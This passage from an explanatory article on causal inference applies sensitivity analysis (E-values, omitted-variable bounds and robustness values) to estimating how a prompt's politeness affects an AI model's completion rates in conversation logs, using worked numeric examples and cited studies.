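If the log contains everything the model read, including the system prompt, memory notes and earlier turns, the user's expertise is no longer a hidden confounder. The analyst can adjust for the recorded text or send it to the model again with a different tone. Some products make this easier. Willison found that in 2025 Claude's memory retrieved past chats through visible tool calls, so an analyst with a log of those calls can see when it did so.

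Proxies also don't help separate politeness from the clarity or detail that comes with it. In the law firm example, the 2 points are the effect of polite messages as people write them, with the product held fixed. To isolate politeness, the analyst would also have to adjust for the rest of the text, which brings back the problem of overlap.

A company that wants to know how tone affects its own assistant should therefore log the full input instead of searching for proxies. The method is mainly useful to outsiders and to anyone studying old logs whose hidden context nobody saved.

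## Sensitivity analysis

The methods described so far all need assumptions, and most of those assumptions are probably at least slightly false. A sensitivity analysis shows how false an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. For example, an analyst with an old log and no believable proxies can't remove the influence of hidden context, but can calculate how strong that influence would have to be to overturn the result. Researchers do this on a small scale when they allow for an instrument's direct effect or for a mismatch between a negative control and the main comparison.

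Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, credit early work by Cornfield and colleagues on smoking and lung cancer with helping to start the field. Cornfield's team showed that a hidden trait that led people both to smoke and to get cancer could explain the whole association only if it were sufficiently more common among smokers than nonsmokers. If smokers had ten times the cancer risk of nonsmokers, for example, the trait would have to be at least ten times as common among smokers.

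### The E-value

In the first log of 1,000 requests, the model completed 86% of the polite requests and 66% of the curt ones, a ratio of 1.30. Suppose the log didn't record difficulty. We want to know how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to produce this ratio if politeness had no effect.

Ding and VanderWeele describe a confounder by two ratios. The imbalance is how many times as common one of its levels is among polite prompts as among curt ones, taking the level with the largest ratio. The influence is how many times higher the completion rate is at the confounder's best level than at its worst, among prompts with the same tone. They proved that the confounder can inflate the observed ratio by at most the bounding factor

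B = (imbalance × influence) / (imbalance + influence − 1)

Easy requests make up 80% of the polite prompts and 20% of the curt ones, so the imbalance is 4. The model completes 90% of easy curt requests and 60% of hard curt requests, so the influence is 1.5 (slightly lower for polite requests). The bounding factor is 4 × 1.5 / (4 + 1.5 − 1) = 1.33. This is more than the observed ratio of 1.30, so a confounder as strong as difficulty could explain the whole gap.

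To see where the formula comes from, suppose tone has no effect and the model completes 90% of easy requests and 60% of hard ones. With an imbalance of 4, the ratio of completion rates is largest when all the polite requests are easy and a quarter of the curt ones are. The rates are then 90% and 67.5%, a ratio of 1.33. In the log, 80% of the polite requests and 20% of the curt ones are easy, which would give rates of 84% and 66%, a ratio of 1.27. Difficulty therefore explains most of the gap but not all, which agrees with the 2 points that remained after adjustment.

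VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, reduce the two ratios to a single number by setting them equal. The E-value is the smallest value of both that could explain the observed ratio, RR:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For the log, the E-value is 1.30 + √(1.30 × 0.30) ≈ 1.93. A hidden property that is 1.93 times as common among polite prompts and raises the completion rate 1.93-fold could explain the gap, but one that is weaker in both respects could not. VanderWeele and Ding also recommend calculating the E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1. In the log, that end is 1.21, and its E-value is 1.72.

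Difficulty could explain the gap even though its influence, 1.5, is below 1.93, because a larger imbalance can make up for a smaller influence. At an influence of 1.5, an imbalance of 3.3 is enough. But the bounding factor is always smaller than either ratio, so a property that changes the completion rate less than 1.30-fold can't explain the gap alone, however unevenly it is distributed.

### What an E-value depends on

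A very small p-value doesn't imply a large E-value. VanderWeele and Ding compare two results on breastfeeding. Its association with childhood leukaemia had a p-value below 0.001 but an E-value of only 1.8, while its association with ovarian cancer had a p-value of 0.006 and an E-value of 3.4. The leukaemia result is less likely to be chance, but weaker confounding could explain it.

Conversation logs are prone to the same pattern because they are large. With enough conversations, a ratio of 1.02 is highly significant, but its E-value is still only 1.16. Many effects of tone are about this small. In the WildChat experiment, replies to non-polite prompts were about 1.03 times as long as replies to polite ones. If that ratio had come from a log instead of an experiment, its E-value would have been about 1.19.

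VanderWeele and Ding propose no threshold for a good E-value, but *State Trends of Cannabis Liberalization as a Causal Driver*, a study of cancer rates, describes 1.25 as the usual minimum for a causal relationship. A log in which the model completed 75% of polite requests and 72% of curt ones would meet that minimum, yet many kinds of hidden context could produce the same gap.

The E-value also depends on which outcome the analyst counts. In the same log, the model failed to complete 34% of curt requests and 14% of polite ones, a ratio of 2.43 with an E-value of 4.3. This is much higher than the E-value of 1.93 for completions, although the data are the same. But difficulty also has a larger effect on failures, up to 4.75-fold, and its bounding factor is 2.45, again just enough to explain the gap. An E-value is therefore informative only when compared with the strength of plausible confounders,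 measured on the same outcome. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends naming specific confounders and comparing the E-value with the associations of measured variables.

An auditor who finds no difference between two groups of prompts can use the same calculation in reverse. If the observed ratio is 1.00, a confounder would need an imbalance and an influence of about 1.43 each to hide a true ratio of 1.10.

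### The omitted-variable bound

According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), methods descended from Cornfield's method work best when the outcome is yes-or-no and the effect is measured as a ratio. But analysts who adjust for the text of a prompt usually want to estimate a difference, measured for example in percentage points or tokens. Any representation they use to adjust for the rest of the text also omits some of it.

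Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, derived a general bound on the bias from omitted variables, and Lin and colleagues adapted it to text:

|estimate − isolated effect| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D

| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| σ | Typical error when predicting the output from the feature and the representation | The data |
| ν | Typical size of the weights that balance prompts with and without the feature | The data |
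| C_Y | Influence of the omitted text on the output; its square is the share of the remaining variation in the output that the omitted text explains | An assumption |
| C_D | Influence of the omitted text on the weights; its square is the proportional increase in ν² when the weights take the omitted text into account | An assumption |

"Typical" here means the root mean square. Lin and colleagues call σ² "fidelity" and ν² "overlap", and smaller is better for both.

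From a log that doesn't record difficulty, an analyst would find σ = 0.415 and ν = 2. Someone who knew the difficulty of each request could calculate C_Y = 0.289 and C_D = 0.75. The bound is then 0.415 × 2 × 0.289 × 0.75 = 0.18, or 18 points, which equals the bias in the raw 20-point gap. So adjusting for an omitted variable of this strength can't reduce the estimated effect below 2 points.

This result is consistent with the bounding factor, by which difficulty could explain the whole gap, because the two analyses allow different logs. With an imbalance of 4, every polite request in the log could be easy. Such a log would contain no polite versions of hard requests, so the weights would be infinite, which a C_D of 0.75 rules out.

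The bound is usually too pessimistic. In the exact formula of Chernozhukov and colleagues, the bias also depends on the correlation between the errors in the predicted output and the errors in the weights. If these errors are uncorrelated, an omitted variable can explain all the remaining variation in both the feature and the output without causing any bias. Lin and colleagues assume a perfect correlation, which happens to be right for the log. In the main example in *Long Story Short*, none of the recorded variables had a correlation above one half, and a correlation of one half would halve the bound.

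### Robustness values

Lin and colleagues define the robustness value as |estimate / (σν)|, the value of C_Y × C_D at which the bound reaches zero, so the sign of the effect becomes uncertain. For the raw gap in the log, the robustness value is 0.20 / (0.415 × 2) = 0.24. For difficulty, C_Y × C_D is 0.22, just below this value.

Overlap has a large influence on this number. If e is the probability that a prompt has the feature, given its representation, then ν² is the average of 1/e + 1/(1 − e). Suppose the estimate is 10 points and σ is 0.4:

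| Probability of a polite wording | ν | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for every kind of prompt | 2 | 0.125 |
| 5% for some kinds, 95% for the others | 4.6 | 0.054 |

With even probabilities, the sign of the estimated effect becomes uncertain if the omitted text explains 12.5% of the remaining variation in the output and raises ν² by 12.5%, but 5.4% for both is enough when the probabilities are uneven. Estimates for rare features are also sensitive to omitted text, even when the features are unrelated to everything else. Only 5.6% of the Claude.ai conversations were polite, so ν would be at least 4.3 in a study of politeness in those conversations.

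Chernozhukov and colleagues use the same name for a slightly different quantity. Theirs is the percentage of remaining variation that a confounder must explain on both sides to bring the end of the confidence interval to zero. By their definition, the 0.125 in the table would be 11.7% without sampling error and lower with it. The two quantities are close when both are small, but a reader comparing studies needs to know which one each study used.

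An inaccurate estimate can have a high robustness value. The estimate is in the numerator, so bias that exaggerates an effect also makes it look more robust. In the log, the raw gap of 20 points has a robustness value of 0.24. Adjusting for difficulty gives the correct estimate, 2 points, which has a robustness value of 0.02.

### Evidence from reviews and weight-loss posts

Lin and colleagues tested whether robustness values are still a useful guide in practice. In the Amazon reviews, the robustness value generally rose as the estimates became more accurate. The gain in predicting the outcome outweighed the loss of overlap.

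They then made the simulated outcome depend on the categories in a more complicated way. For one feature, informal internet language, the robustness value stayed about the same until they had adjusted for six categories, then dropped sharply. The estimate began to move away from the true effect at the same point, although its confidence interval still contained the true effect. The drop was therefore a useful sign that the representation contained too much information about the feature. But the outcomes came entirely from ten known categories, and the omissions in real prompts are much less clearly defined.

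The weight-loss posts were a more realistic but less decisive test, since every confidence interval included zero. The two highest robustness values belonged to the list of facts from GPT-3.5 and to SenteCon-Empath, which uses a language model to score a text on categories such as exercise and healing. SenteCon-Empath gave the estimate closest to the clinical trial's, and the list of facts gave a more conservative one. The MiniLM embedding came almost as close to the trial's estimate but had only a middling robustness value, because its overlap was poor.

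For several representations, the estimate of ν² was negative, even though ν² is an average of squares and can't be negative. Lin and colleagues suspect noise because the values were small, but they note that a negative estimate can also indicate a severe lack of overlap. In either case, a robustness value calculated from a negative estimate is unreliable.

### Calibrating by deliberate omission

An analyst can't tell whether a robustness value of 0.125 is reassuring without some idea of how strong the omitted text might be. Lin and colleagues used known categories to get a sense of scale. They removed movement, science, exercise and healing from SenteCon-Empath one at a time, refitted the models, and calculated the C_Y and C_D of the missing category. All four categories might matter for weight loss. In each case, the lower bound on the effect moved towards zero but stayed well above it.

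They also masked drug names, body weights, and words such as "gain" and "loss" in the posts themselves. This removed much more information, but the lower bound remained positive, so omitted text as strong as the masked words would not have changed the estimate's sign. However, the bound is calculated from the point estimate and ignores sampling error, which alone could have changed the sign.

The same steps work for prompts. Suppose dropping the topic from a representation gives C_Y = 0.2 and C_D = 0.15, a product of 0.03. If the estimated effect of politeness has a robustness value of 0.125, the omitted properties would need a product about four times that of topic to make the sign of the effect uncertain.

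Chernozhukov and colleagues used recorded variables in this way to study 401(k) plans, retirement savings accounts that some US employers offer. They estimated that eligibility raised a person's net financial assets by about $9,000. A hidden characteristic of employers could overturn this result if it were as strong a confounder as income, but not if it were only a quarter as strong. They argue that no hidden characteristic is likely to be as strong a confounder as income, since pay is a main reason people choose a job.

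That argument is harder to make for a conversation log. A log records the topic and length of a message but often not the system prompt, and an instruction to answer in one sentence could affect the length of the reply more than anything the user writes. Recorded properties are a good benchmark only if there is reason to think the unrecorded ones are weaker. Dropping a category can also understate its importance, because the remaining categories carry some of the same information. For example, a post about exercise will often score highly on movement too.

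Critics of sensitivity analysis complain that researchers can choose whatever parameters make their results look robust. VanderWeele and Ding consider this criticism reasonable, and prefer the E-value partly because it requires no choice of parameters. But readers still have to judge whether a confounder strong enough to explain away the estimated effect is plausible.

The phrase "without assumptions" in Ding and VanderWeele's title has a similar limit. They need no assumptions about the confounder to calculate how strong it must be to explain away a result. But to conclude that the true effect is at least a certain size, a researcher has to assume an upper bound on the strength of the confounding. These calculations also don't cover every source of error. For example, if a classifier labels sarcastic prompts as polite, the estimate can be wrong even without confounding.

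### Prompts without comparable counterparts

A log may contain no comparable prompts for some requests. For example, 100 of 1,000 requests might be curt follow-ups such as "no, shorter", with no similar polite requests in the log. The estimated effect of politeness on the other 900 is 2 points. The model completed 60% of the follow-ups, but the log contains no evidence of how many it would have completed if they had been polite.

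That unknown rate lies between 0% and 100%, so the effect on the follow-ups lies between −60 and +40 points. The average effect over all 1,000 requests therefore lies between 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 60 = −4.2 and 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 40 = +5.8 points, before allowing for sampling error. These are worst-case bounds, and their width in points equals the percentage of prompts without counterparts. If we assume that politeness changes the completion rate of follow-ups by at most 10 points in either direction, the bounds on the average effect narrow to 0.8 and 2.8 points.

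An analyst who rejects every assumption about confounding has to treat all the prompts this way. In the original log, the effect of politeness would then lie between −40 and +60 points. For a yes-or-no outcome, such bounds are always 100 points wide and include zero. For the length of a reply, they are infinite unless the model has a maximum output length.

The analyst could instead leave out the follow-ups and report the effect for the other 900 requests. This is often sensible, but it changes the estimand, because the result no longer describes the whole collection. A researcher with query access and the earlier turns could also write "Could you make it shorter, please?", run it, and measure the unknown rate.

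None of these bounds help when the estimand is undefined, as is the effect of dialect with grammar, vocabulary and spelling held fixed. Worst-case bounds would put the missing completion rates between 0% and 100%, but those rates don't exist. The omitted-variable bound fails too, because weights based on the full text would be infinite and no finite C_D is large enough. An analyst who uses a representation of the text will still get a robustness value, with no sign in it that the estimand is undefined.

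### Testing a sensitivity assumption with new prompts

A researcher with query access can measure part of a hidden confounder's strength, which usually remains a matter of judgement in a study of people. Suppose the researcher suspects that polite users get complete replies more often because they paste in the whole contract. The researcher can run a sample of requests with and without the contract, keeping the tone the same. If the contract raises the completion rate from 70% to 77%, its influence is 1.1. That is less than the observed ratio of 1.30, so pasting alone can't explain the gap, however much more often polite users do it.

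This tests only a confounder that the researcher has thought of, and several weak ones together could still explain the gap. The experiment also doesn't measure the imbalance, which depends on how users behave, but the imbalance doesn't matter when the confounder's influence is small enough.

Analysts can also use new data to estimate the combined strength of all the variables they omitted. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) did this for a different problem, predicting how well a model will perform on new questions, in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*. They used GPT-4.1's results on a set of mathematics problems to predict its results on altered versions, adjusting for observable differences in the text. The predictions were too optimistic. They then increased the assumed strength of the omitted variables until the worst-case prediction matched the model's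 actual performance.

The strength an omitted variable needed to account for the error was much greater for problems whose underlying logic had changed than for problems with only surface changes, such as different numbers. A sensible measure should show this difference. The method gives only the minimum strength that could account for the error, because an omitted variable can cause less bias than the bound allows.

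A study of prompts could apply the same idea to a feature that can be edited cleanly. Suppose the adjusted estimate from a log is that the word "please" raises the completion rate by 9 points. The researcher then adds or deletes "please" in the same prompts, runs both versions, and finds an effect of 1 point, so the log estimate was off by 8 points. If σν is 0.8, the omitted properties must have a combined strength of at least 0.08 / 0.8 = 0.10, and an assumed maximum of 0.05 would be too low.

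The result is also relevant to politeness in general, which can't be edited in isolation. If the estimate for politeness from the log is 10 points with a robustness value of 0.125, omitted properties with a strength of 0.10 could reduce the effect to 2 points. This comparison assumes that politeness and the word "please" are accompanied by mostly the same hidden properties. It also assumes that the word has the same effect in the new runs as in the original conversations, which might not be true if the log lacks the system prompts.

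Using an estimate of the strength of omitted variables from an unrelated dataset would be unwise. Elsewhere in the 2026 paper, the team trained models to perform well under an assumed strength of omitted variables. The models performed best on new data at an assumed strength of about 0.8 for predicting the emotional tone of sentences, but about 0.06 for detecting hate speech. Assuming greater strengths than these made the models worse.
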